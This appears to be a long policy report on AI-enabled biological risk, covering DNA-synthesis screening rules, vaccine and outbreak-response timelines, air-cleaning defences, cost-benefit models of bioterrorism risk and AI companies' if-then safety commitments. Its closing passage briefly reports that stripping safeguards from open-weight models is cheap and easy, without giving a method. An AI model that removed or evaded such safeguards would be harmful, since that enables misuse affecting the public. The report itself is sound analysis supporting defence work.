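The cost of screening falls hardest on small companies, because large sellers can spread the cost of software and specialist staff over many orders. A small seller may have to raise its prices or leave the market. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the biggest firms, so self-interest may explain why so many of them want regulation.

Cost has threatened screening standards before. As DNA became cheaper in the late 2000s, companies had less revenue from each order to pay for expert review. In 2009, two of the largest makers proposed dropping that review and using only an automated check against a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. After criticism, they withdrew the plan within about two months.

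Supporters of regulation reply that the present system already puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A seller that skips screening can charge less or deliver sooner, and Gammack expects that some company will eventually put revenue ahead of screening. Requiring every seller to screen would remove that advantage. Smaller firms can buy screening from specialist companies or use an open-source tool instead of building their own systems, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that public NIST standards would make this easier. The argument is persuasive about software but less so about staffing, because someone still has to investigate suspicious customers, and a small firm may have nobody trained to do it.

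Another objection is that the federal policy covers only buyers who depend on grants, so an attacker can avoid it by not using grant money. The policy still has some indirect effect, because a supplier that wants federal customers must set up a screening system, which it can then use for all customers. Esvelt hopes companies will do so, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report on the policy.

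Foreign sellers are harder for the United States to regulate, although many want American customers. US buyers purchase 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole US market than to the November policy, which leaves out private buyers. Distrust between the United States and China also makes it harder for companies to warn each other about suspicious customers.

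Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order, though the share of orders caught could be higher because the largest companies are more likely to screen. Since the remaining companies would miss such an order, Sentinel Bio also wants to keep would-be attackers from finding out which companies are weak. The requirement to report flagged orders helps too, because a failed attempt could then lead to an investigation.

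Desktop synthesis machines let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, and the new policy also requires each machine to block any job that a verified screening tool has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. However, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange existing ones but does not require them to, so older machines could remain in use for years. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

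Lists of known threats have a more basic limit, since a new design may not resemble anything on them. In 2006, the federal advisory board suggested that experts consider rules based on what a sequence does, but noted that scientists did not agree on how to identify dangerous sequences. Twenty years later, the framework's second stage was supposed to move toward such rules, but companies were still waiting for instructions less than two weeks before it was due to start.

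The Microsoft repair shows that software can catch many altered versions of known proteins, but not that it could recognise a harmful protein unlike any known one, because there would be no original to compare it with. How much this matters depends on what AI can design. The AI-written viruses that have worked so far were close relatives of a known virus, and dangerous designs of that kind would be easier to recognise than something entirely new. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain a list of dangerous sequences and an algorithm for identifying them, so it can respond as designs change.

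NIST may struggle to do all this on time. The policy gives the government 340 days to phase in the requirements, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has much to do in little time and that its funding is uncertain. If NIST is late in verifying the screening tools, suppliers may be unable to qualify by October 2027. Esvelt also expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

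Screening also can't block every route to a dangerous pathogen. Specialists cited by Epstein and colleagues point out that there are other ways to obtain one, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

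## How long outbreak detection and vaccines take

If screening fails, the remaining defences have to deal with an outbreak that has already begun. Disease monitoring, vaccines, drugs, respirators and cleaner indoor air help whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack.

Public targets for these defences, such as a vaccine in 100 days, usually measure response time, which starts when somebody recognises an outbreak. Lead time also includes the years of preparation that make a fast response possible, so response times can make a defence look much quicker to build than it is.

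### Finding an outbreak early

If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner means there are one-eighth as many infections to contain. Doctors usually discover new diseases by testing people who are already ill. Genetic monitoring checks sewage or samples from air travellers for viruses, so it can detect infections in people who have not seen a doctor.

Governments can build outbreak detection systems fairly quickly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national wastewater programme in September 2020, eight months after scientists published the COVID-19 genome, and began sampling arriving air travellers a year later. Both programmes started too late to warn of the pandemic.

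Most routine wastewater tests look for specific known viruses. To find an unexpected one, a laboratory has to read a large share of the genetic material in a sample and pick out the few fragments that don't match what is normally there. This method costs more and can miss a virus while it is still rare. A modified version of a known virus might trigger a routine test, but staff could mistake it for the ordinary one.

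The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) lists early detection among the weaknesses that outbreaks exposed in 2025. H5N1 avian influenza, for example, spread through US poultry and dairy cattle and infected some people. The Secretariat wants governments to agree in advance on the funding and work that any alarm would trigger, much as Panjabi wants triggers for AI and biology. Without such agreements, officials may spend the time gained by earlier detection deciding what to do.

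### From a genome to a vaccine

Scientists published the COVID-19 genome on 11 January 2020, and a regulator authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days later. By then 1.6 million people had died, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development.

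The international 100 Days Mission aims to have tests, a first set of drugs, and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, that deadline would have been 20 April 2020. The table compares CEPI's plan with the steps for the first vaccine, using dates that Pfizer and BioNTech announced.

| Step | COVID-19 | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Genome to first human dose | 103 days | about 5 weeks |
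| First human dose to start of large trial | 95 days | about 8 weeks for all testing before authorisation |
| Start of large trial to final result | 114 days | continues after authorisation |
| Final result to authorisation | 14 days | about 1 week |
| Total | 326 days | about 14 weeks |

Human trials took 209 of the 326 days in 2020. The plan would save 228 days, about two-thirds of them by shortening the trials. Regulators would authorise the vaccine for people at highest risk once it had produced the expected immune response, before anyone knew how well it prevented disease. If regulators still required a full efficacy trial, CEPI estimated that existing methods would take 250 to 300 days, only 26 to 76 days faster than in 2020.

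CEPI acknowledges that authorising a vaccine on less evidence has risks. The US regulator approved a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in 2023 and suspended it in August 2025 because of serious side effects, mostly in people over 65. That vaccine had gone through a much slower process than the one planned for a pandemic. In a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, the risk may be worth taking, but regulators would have to agree beforehand what evidence is enough.

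The plan also assumes that researchers already have a well-tested vaccine for a close relative of the new virus. For a virus unlike any they have prepared for, the expected time is at least 200 to 230 days. Developing vaccines in advance therefore has some value against AI-assisted attacks if, as Kaelber expects, attackers in the near term alter known viruses instead of inventing new ones.

Imperial College London estimated, in modelling cited in CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, that vaccines available within 100 days would have prevented 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. But the 100-day target is for a vaccine to be ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture. Making enough doses and getting them to people takes longer.

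G7 leaders endorsed the goal in June 2021. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded that the goal was "not yet achievable in many areas". Preparing for a 100-day response has therefore already taken more than four and a half years.

### What happened in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the Ebola virus and had no approved vaccine. The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India developed a vaccine using the same technology as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. They began the first human trial on 13 July, day 59 of the outbreak. By then the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*.

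The 100th day after the declaration was 23 August. Three weeks later, CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reported a total of more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths. The Oxford vaccine did not enter an efficacy trial until 30 November, day 199, when the country had more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins* reports that a World Health Organization (WHO) representative expected the first results in January 2027, which would be at least 231 days after the declaration.

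Pfizer and BioNTech started their large COVID-19 trial 198 days after the virus's genome was published. By this measure, the response in 2026 was no faster than in 2020. The comparison is harsh because the COVID-19 vaccines had far more funding and the Ebola trial is in a region where insecurity makes it hard to trace patients. But scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007 and already had a vaccine for a close relative, so this should have been one of the easier cases for the 100 Days Mission.

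The long delay came after the vaccine had been developed. Researchers took 59 days to launch the first human trial and another 140 to begin the efficacy trial, even though hundreds of thousands of doses were ready throughout those 140 days. Before the efficacy trial could begin, they had to collect safety and immune data, and then a WHO advisory group and the Congolese regulator had to review the vaccine. Between mid-September and the end of November, the country confirmed about 440 new cases a week.

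The efficacy trial had opened in October with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed for the related Ebola virus. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* says researchers wanted to learn whether it reduces severe illness and death from Bundibugyo. Testing an existing vaccine was a sensible use of the time, but nobody yet knows whether Ervebo works against Bundibugyo.

In Uganda, a trial of a vaccine against another relative, Sudan virus, began four days after officials confirmed an outbreak in January 2025. The doses were already in the country. According to Zawya's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda*, researchers had written the trial plan and trained their teams during an outbreak in 2022. Starting the trial in four days thus depended on more than two years of preparation and on already having a candidate vaccine for Sudan virus.

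### Drugs and diagnostic tests

Drugs can help people who are already infected, and a drug that works against a whole family of viruses could be ready before a new one appears. Few such drugs are close to approval. Of the diseases other than COVID-19 that the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks, only chikungunya, Ebola and mpox have a drug in late-stage trials. Clinical development of all three drug candidates for MERS, a coronavirus disease, has stopped.

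Outbreaks often end before researchers can finish a trial, which is why a trial of an Ebola drug ended early in 2025. Companies also have little reason to keep developing a drug that people may never need, and the last developer of one mpox drug left the field to work on obesity and other metabolic diseases.

Tests for new diseases also routinely miss the 100-day target. Developers need samples of the virus to check that a test works, and more than 90% of the developers the Secretariat and its partners consulted named access to samples as a critical constraint. The world spent $17 million on developing tests for the priority diseases other than COVID-19 in the 2024 financial year.

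Preparation for H5N1 is uneven. Regulators have approved 18 vaccines against it, but no drug specifically for H5N1 is in clinical trials, so doctors would use general influenza drugs. No rapid bedside test is in late development. Total research spending on H5N1 was about $50 million in 2024, similar to what the world spent on related coronaviruses before COVID-19.

### Whether readiness rose or fell

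Funding for readiness was already falling before the large US cuts of 2025. In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases, excluding two that the Secretariat had just added. Funding for technologies that work across many diseases rose by 21%, but much of that came from the United States.

In August 2025 the US government ended 22 projects, with a listed value of $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccine. It also cancelled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu. CEPI provided $54.3 million to keep that vaccine in development, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). This is less than 8% of what Moderna lost.

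The United States also closed a programme for new COVID-19 vaccines and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs, and it dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had promised CEPI $150 million. These decisions affect other countries because few others pay for the work. In 2024, the US government supplied 86% of the world's funding for Ebola research and all of it for Marburg, a similar disease. Britain, France and Germany have also announced cuts, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found no government replacing the lost funding.

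Some preparations also advanced. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet a WHO standard for well-functioning systems, and a new African agency should help them rely on each other's decisions. A coalition to develop antiviral drugs was due to start work in 2026, though with limited money. Britain has funded its AI Biosecurity Lab, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has committed to buying up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford Ebola vaccine if it works.

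On balance, readiness probably fell in 2025 and 2026. Better regulators will speed up some responses, but they can't approve vaccines that nobody has paid to develop. The Secretariat's chair, Mona Nemer, described a "widening gap between what science can do" and what politics and finance allow. That gap would widen if science improved while budgets stayed flat, even without any new threat, so it differs from the gap between AI's dangers and the defences against them.

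The trend may soon become harder to follow. The Secretariat closes in March 2027 and has not settled who will continue its yearly scorecard, and several other bodies that monitor preparedness are due to end by 2028.

#### Treaties

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after three years of negotiation. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and on who gets access to the vaccines and drugs that companies make using those samples. The annex was still unfinished in January 2026, and countries planned to finish it in May. They must sign and then ratify the agreement before it can bind them, so the whole process will take well over three years.

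The Biological Weapons Convention has a much longer record of delay. It took effect in 1975 without a system for verifying that countries comply, and talks on creating one collapsed in 2001. Members set up a working group in 2022 to look at the problem again. Verification is difficult because a laboratory that makes vaccines can closely resemble one that makes weapons.

### What AI speeds up

Defenders can also use AI, and some specialists think this will narrow the gap. Kaelber argues in War on the Rocks that AI tools for biology are on course to produce cures before they cause harm. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, added AI to its list of 15 priority technologies for stopping pandemics. It wants investment in AI that detects unusual patterns of disease, designs countermeasures and helps investigators tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one.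 The commission gave no dates or funding amounts for these proposals, but it said the data, test facilities and experts must be in place before a crisis.

AI is clearly useful for detecting outbreaks, which is often difficult because the warning signs are scattered across hospitals, farms and laboratories. VISTA, a system from the University of California, Davis, identifies animal viruses that seem likely to infect other species, so researchers know which to watch. But software can only search the data it receives, so it can't compensate for a region with no laboratory or a government that conceals an outbreak.

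AI speeds up vaccine design more directly than any other step. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says AI reduces development from years to months. But the first COVID-19 vaccine took less than 11 months in 2020, mainly because scientists had already spent years studying coronaviruses and mRNA. Even if AI had cut the 103 days between the genome and the first human dose to zero, the vaccine would still have taken 223 days. In the Ebola outbreak, instant design and production would not have shortened the 140-day wait between the first human trial and the efficacy trial.

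AI could save more time by helping scientists design vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Researchers have used it to map surface proteins across the family that includes dengue and Zika, which may help identify vaccine targets. MIT's VaxSeer predicts which strains of seasonal influenza will spread, and its strain choices were better than WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. CEPI is building a larger system to connect data from every stage of vaccine development.

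There are already more promising vaccine and drug candidates than anyone is taking through trials. Apart from COVID-19 products, the only one on the Secretariat's list to move from mid-stage to late-stage trials in the latest year was an mpox vaccine for children. More candidates will be of limited use unless somebody pays to test them.

The most valuable discovery for trials would be an early sign in the blood that reliably shows whether a vaccine protects people. The 100-day plan depends on such signs for its largest saving of time, and CEPI hopes computer modelling can help find them. But scientists have agreed on few so far, and the Secretariat found no new ones in its latest review.

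Manufacture has become faster for reasons other than AI. The Serum Institute made its Ebola doses in two weeks because it already had a factory and knew the technology. A pandemic would require billions of doses. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* describes a plan to secure capacity for one to two billion, and CEPI is seeking another $2.5 billion for the wider programme. AI may help run these factories, but it doesn't build them, and it hasn't solved delivery problems such as war, a lack of refrigeration and distrust of vaccines.

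AI therefore speeds up steps that were already quick. This is still useful, particularly if it leads to better vaccines as well as faster ones. But attackers can skip the slow steps, so the same improvement in design can help them sooner than it helps the public.

### An attacker who changes the virus

Kevin Esvelt thinks defenders can't rely on vaccines against the most capable attackers. In the post that Smith quotes in Noahpinion, he argues that someone with a good enough design tool could keep producing versions of a virus that escape immunity. Each new vaccine would arrive too late or protect against the wrong version.

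A virus can evolve naturally faster than manufacturers update vaccines against it. WHO named the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and Britain authorised the first vaccine updated for it nearly nine months later, even though regulators had not required a new efficacy trial. By then, newer forms of Omicron had replaced the one in the vaccine. Manufacturers would fall further behind if someone were changing the virus deliberately.

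The older vaccines still gave considerable protection against severe illness from Omicron, though, so viruses usually escape immunity only partly. The design tool Esvelt has in mind doesn't exist yet, and its user would still face trade-offs between a virus's traits. His argument is a good reason not to depend on vaccines alone, but they could still help against an attacker with one virus or after a laboratory accident.

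Drugs have a similar weakness. Kaelber thinks AI can already help people alter viruses so that existing drugs no longer work. But physical barriers such as respirators and air filters remove particles from the air whatever the virus inside them looks like, so an attacker can't defeat them by changing the virus's surface.

### Respirators and cleaner air

A respirator works from the first day of an outbreak if people have one that fits and are willing to wear it. The common N95 type filters out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. A government could buy and store enough respirators in months when demand is low, but it takes much longer when every country is ordering at once, as happened early in 2020, when hospitals ran short. Stocks also expire, so governments have to keep paying to replace them even if they go unused.

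Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs can all make indoor air cleaner. Cleaner air protects people without their having to do anything, and it would also reduce colds and influenza in ordinary years. A portable filter takes minutes to install, but refitting a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take many years. ASHRAE, the professional body that sets ventilation standards in the United States, published a standard for reducing airborne infection in July 2023, after about six months of work. As with DNA screening, adopting the standard takes longer than writing it. Building owners generally don't have to follow it, and they would pay for the equipment while other people got most of the benefit.

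None of these measures has to be perfect. Steph Guerra explained on a RAND podcast that RAND's biosecurity strategy combines nine measures because no single one is certain to work. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each measure prevents 40% of the infections that would otherwise occur. One measure reduces the number to 1.8 and two reduce it to about 1.1, so the outbreak still grows. A third reduces it to 0.65, so the outbreak shrinks.

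That calculation assumes that every measure works everywhere people infect each other, but few people wear respirators at home, and office air filters don't protect passengers on a crowded bus. The measures might also have to last most of a year, because the first COVID-19 vaccine took that long to arrive.

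## When to start preparing if forecasts are unreliable

A planner who doesn't trust any single forecast can consider several possible dates for a threat's arrival and check whether they change when work on a defence should start. For some defences, the start date is the same in every case.

### Three defences and three dates

As an illustration, suppose work on three defences begins at the start of 2027, and the capability they guard against becomes widely usable in mid-2028, mid-2030 or mid-2032. The table gives the margin in years.

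| Lead time | Ready | Early date (mid-2028) | Middle date (mid-2030) | Late date (mid-2032) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Start of 2028 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| 3 years | Start of 2030 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 6 years | Start of 2033 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The one-year defence would be ready in time for every date considered, while the six-year defence would be late for all of them. The date matters only for the three-year defence. A planner who wants the six-year defence therefore has no reason to wait for a better forecast, but work on the one-year defence could start as late as mid-2027 and still meet the early date.

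Actual lead times cover much of this range. Engineers repaired the DNA-screening software in about a year, Anthropic took 31 months to extend its safeguards to its own contractors, and the US rules on DNA orders will have taken four years from President Biden's order. The hardest measures in the defence strategy RAND (2026) published in August take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). If work on them began at the start of 2027, they would not be ready by either the early or the middle date.

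Suppose that forecasters expect the capability in mid-2035 and it arrives in mid-2030, an error about as large as the one in the virology survey. An institution that wants each defence ready exactly on the forecast date would plan to start the six-year defence in mid-2029, the three-year one in mid-2032 and the one-year one in mid-2034. When the capability arrives early, the institution immediately starts the three-year and one-year defences, which it has not yet begun.

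| Lead time | Margin if timed to the forecast | Margin if started in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −1 | +2.5 |
| 3 years | −3 | +0.5 |
| 6 years | −5 | −2.5 |

Trusting the forecast makes the one-year and three-year defences late when both could have been on time. The six-year defence is late either way, but the delay doubles. It is also the last to finish, although it was the only one under way when the capability arrived. (This assumes that nobody can speed it up.)

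If a capability expected in mid-2030 instead arrives in mid-2035, the one-year defence, started early, will be ready seven and a half years before it is needed. In that time, equipment may expire and software may go out of date. The six-year defence will be ready only two and a half years early. Long projects are the least likely to finish too soon, which is another reason to start with them.

A planner can allow for forecasting errors by subtracting them from the start date:

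latest start = forecast date − lead time − allowance for error

With a forecast of mid-2035 and an allowance of five years, the one-year defence has to start by mid-2029 and the three-year defence by mid-2027. The six-year defence should have started by mid-2024. The size of the allowance is a matter of judgement, because AI has reached test results earlier than forecasters expected, but they have sometimes overestimated how well it would do in real work.

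### Acting before the evidence is complete

Preparing early enough to allow for large forecast errors means starting projects that may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma."

Waiting also doesn't guarantee a clear answer, because the evidence goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues began publishing interim updates because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks. The best laboratory trial of novices is still one that used models from summer 2025.

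DNA order screening shows how an early measure can become entrenched. Edward You represented the FBI when US officials wrote the 2010 guidance for DNA companies. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. The group did much less about intent, where it had less expertise, and he would now invite people who understand logistics and customer-vendor relations. Biosecurity still rests on that guidance nearly two decades later. But the guidance was probably better than nothing, since officials could later build stricter rules on a practice that many companies already followed.

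Defences are also hard to design when nobody knows how large the danger is. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts and says that poor understanding of the maximum harm AI could enable hampers work on defences.

RAND still recommends starting now, arguing in its August strategy that some safeguards will take years to build, test and put into use, so waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. This argument doesn't depend on the danger already being here. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

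The strategy's nine measures range from limits on access to dangerous information and materials to monitoring, early warning and tracing an attack to its source. Cutting off access may stop a lone individual, but RAND expects that a well-funded group or state could get around such barriers and that deterring it would require higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

The detection measures show why lead times can be long even when the technology is simple. Someone might spread questions across several AI models and orders across several DNA companies, and no single provider would see enough to be alarmed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's main findings, says that spotting the pattern requires a central information-sharing system, which no single organisation can provide. Competing companies and government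 agencies would have to agree on what to share, and legislators might have to clarify whether such sharing is legal. Several of the measures would also be ineffective if the United States acted alone, so their lead time depends on other governments.

A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) similarly says that the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available but do not yet form one system. If so, much of the early work is organisational. That makes starting too early less expensive, but it also means that money alone is unlikely to finish the work quickly in an emergency.

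RAND's strategy covers only events about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. Losses of that size can justify a lot of spending even if they are very unlikely. But sceptics such as Claus Wilke find them the least believable outcome, so the case for starting early is more persuasive for measures that would also help in smaller outbreaks.

In his post for METR, Luca Righetti makes the related argument that an AI company that starts work on a safeguard only after a trial has found a dangerous effect has to improvise or delay its product. He also expects using safeguards early to reduce false refusals, since developers can learn from customers' feedback and from deliberate attempts to break them. Anthropic's rapid loosening of Fable 5's biology filters is consistent with this. But a company can also reduce refusals by accepting more risk, and outsiders can't easily tell whether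 it has done that or improved the safeguard.

### Estimating what an earlier start is worth

How much to spend on an early start depends on how much harm the defence would prevent. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to estimate this. In the report, which he wrote for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, he converts the result of a laboratory trial into expected deaths from one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. In simplified form, the model is:

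expected deaths a year = people able to do it × chance that each one tries × chance of an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

Righetti asks what would happen if AI crossed a threshold that requires both a trial result and an expert judgement. A randomised trial must find that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts must judge that AI has helped produce satisfactory plans for an attack.

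Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows only about sevenfold, while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because most of the added people have no doctorate in laboratory biology. He assumes that people with science degrees but no such doctorate are a fifth as likely as those with one to try an attack in a given year, even after AI has doubled their willingness.

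Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers, which gave a median of 8,000 deaths and a range of 550 to 250,000.

The summary page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures from the full report. It lists a rise in the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths a year and damages of $120 billion. The risk is lower than in the full report, but the value per death is higher, at about $12 million instead of $8 million. The full report's figures are more useful here because the report shows the assumptions behind them.

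The extra deaths are estimated for a hypothetical future AI system. Mid-2025 models did not meet the ten-point condition in the Active Site trial, even on simplified tasks with a harmless virus. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval was an increase of about seven percentage points.

These figures can be used to estimate how many deaths the five-year forecasting error could cause. Suppose the capability Righetti describes arrives in mid-2030, and each of the three defences would prevent half of the additional deaths. Starting in 2027 would shorten the period without the one-year defence by one year, preventing 6,000 expected deaths. It would prevent 18,000 for the three-year defence and 15,000 for the six-year one. The one-year defence gains least because the time it is ready before the capability arrives prevents no deaths.

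Those totals hold only if the capability is certain to arrive in mid-2030. If the chance of that is only one in ten, and other dates are ignored, an early start on the three-year defence prevents an expected 1,800 deaths, a benefit worth about $15 billion. The value falls to about $1.3 billion at the low ends of Righetti's ranges and rises to about $340 billion at the high ends.

A 250-fold range is too wide for any government to set a budget from, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter. Even the low figure is several times the cost of Britain's £165 million biosecurity initiative. It is uncertain whether any programme of that size would halve the additional risk, and the estimate depends on that assumption as much as on the date.

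Righetti's central figures also appear to be medians. A cost-benefit comparison needs averages, which are probably higher because his ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. The model also leaves out attacks by states and anthrax attacks. If AI could help discover new viruses as well, his estimate rises to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

### Objections to an early start

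The numbers depend heavily on how many people would want to start an epidemic, and there is very little evidence on this. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on who gets the most help from AI. It asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun. Righetti assumes that even among capable biologists with doctorates, only about three in ten million would try in a given year. If the true rates were ten times lower for everyone, the value of every early start would also be ten times lower.

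Warnings of attacks that don't happen can make later warnings less effective. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq did use chlorine in bombs in 2007, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed. An official who funded defences because of such a forecast may be harder to persuade next time, even though a 50% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen.

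Restrictions also slow useful research. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Axios reports that the company does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model. Guerra proposes tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data and tools. She points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that researchers already use human genome data under similar arrangements.

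Tiered access would reduce this loss but not remove it, because someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. The loss also starts as soon as the restriction does, but the benefit comes only if the capability arrives. Companies and governments can limit the loss by building a restriction early and imposing it later. Delaying it conflicts with Righetti's advice to learn from early use, although a company could start with a filter that covers only the most dangerous topics.

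A third group of critics would rather spend the money on natural outbreaks. They have a good case against measures that work only on AI misuse, but many of the defences that take longest to put in place also protect against natural outbreaks. According to *Biosecurity and AI Risks and Opportunities*, influenza, COVID-19 and other common respiratory viruses kill more than half a million people a year. Cleaner air that prevented 3% of those deaths would save 15,000 people a year, more than the 12,000 additional deaths in Righetti's central estimate. Planners hardly need a forecast to justify such a programme, because it could be worthwhile even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

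Some of these defences also do not require international agreement. In a separate analysis, RAND examined physical protection against three kinds of airborne disease, including respirators and air-cleaning equipment for one that spreads too fast for vaccines. It concluded that single governments, and possibly philanthropists, could make the necessary investments.

Starting early helps little if funding stops. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) criticises the United States for preparing for biological threats in an "on-again/off-again" way and urges it to keep preparing between emergencies. A six-year programme that loses its budget after two years may have to hire and train staff again if it restarts, so it may need more than four years to finish the work. The cancelled mRNA vaccine projects are a recent example of this risk.

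### Promises to act on a stated result

An if-then commitment is an option between acting now and waiting. A company or government states in advance which result would make it act and what it would do. Anthropic's 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities took this form, as did Panjabi's trigger for alerting the president about avian influenza.

An if-then commitment requires little until the specified result appears, and making the rule public makes it harder to argue about the evidence afterwards. But the trigger has to come early enough to get the defence ready before it is needed. If-then commitments therefore suit quick actions, such as switching on a filter that a company has already built. Work on slow defences has to start at a much earlier signal, or without waiting for one.

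The wording of a company's promise matters too. Suppose it promises to act if a trial shows that AI adds ten percentage points to novices' success rate, the increase in Righetti's threshold. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and the trial is the size of Active Site's, a company that waits for a statistically significant result would miss about half of the models that add ten points.

It could instead promise to act unless the trial rules out a ten-point increase. That rule would catch nearly every such model, but it would also restrict about three in ten of the models that give novices no help. Choosing between the two rules raises the evidence dilemma again, though a larger trial would reduce both kinds of error.

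Companies have not always waited for the stated result before acting. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards as a precaution in 2025, which left outsiders unsure what evidence would count in future. Zvi's complaint about the decision on Mythos 5.2 was similar. A company can also fail to fully carry out its commitment, as Anthropic did when it left its contractors' models unfiltered.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds, to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change has some justification, because one company's restraint achieves less when the same help is available elsewhere, but it also means that the least careful developer can weaken the promises of the others. The Belfer Center warns that company frameworks are not standardised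 and are vulnerable to competitive pressure.

Putting a commitment into government policy doesn't make it safe either, as the long delay in replacing the DNA-screening framework showed.

Once a company has released an open-weight model, it can do little about a worrying test result. Guerra's team at RAND tested several such models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". Guerra is unsure whether anyone will ever build safeguards that resist tampering. The company therefore has to set the threshold, test the model and decide how to respond to the result before releasing it.
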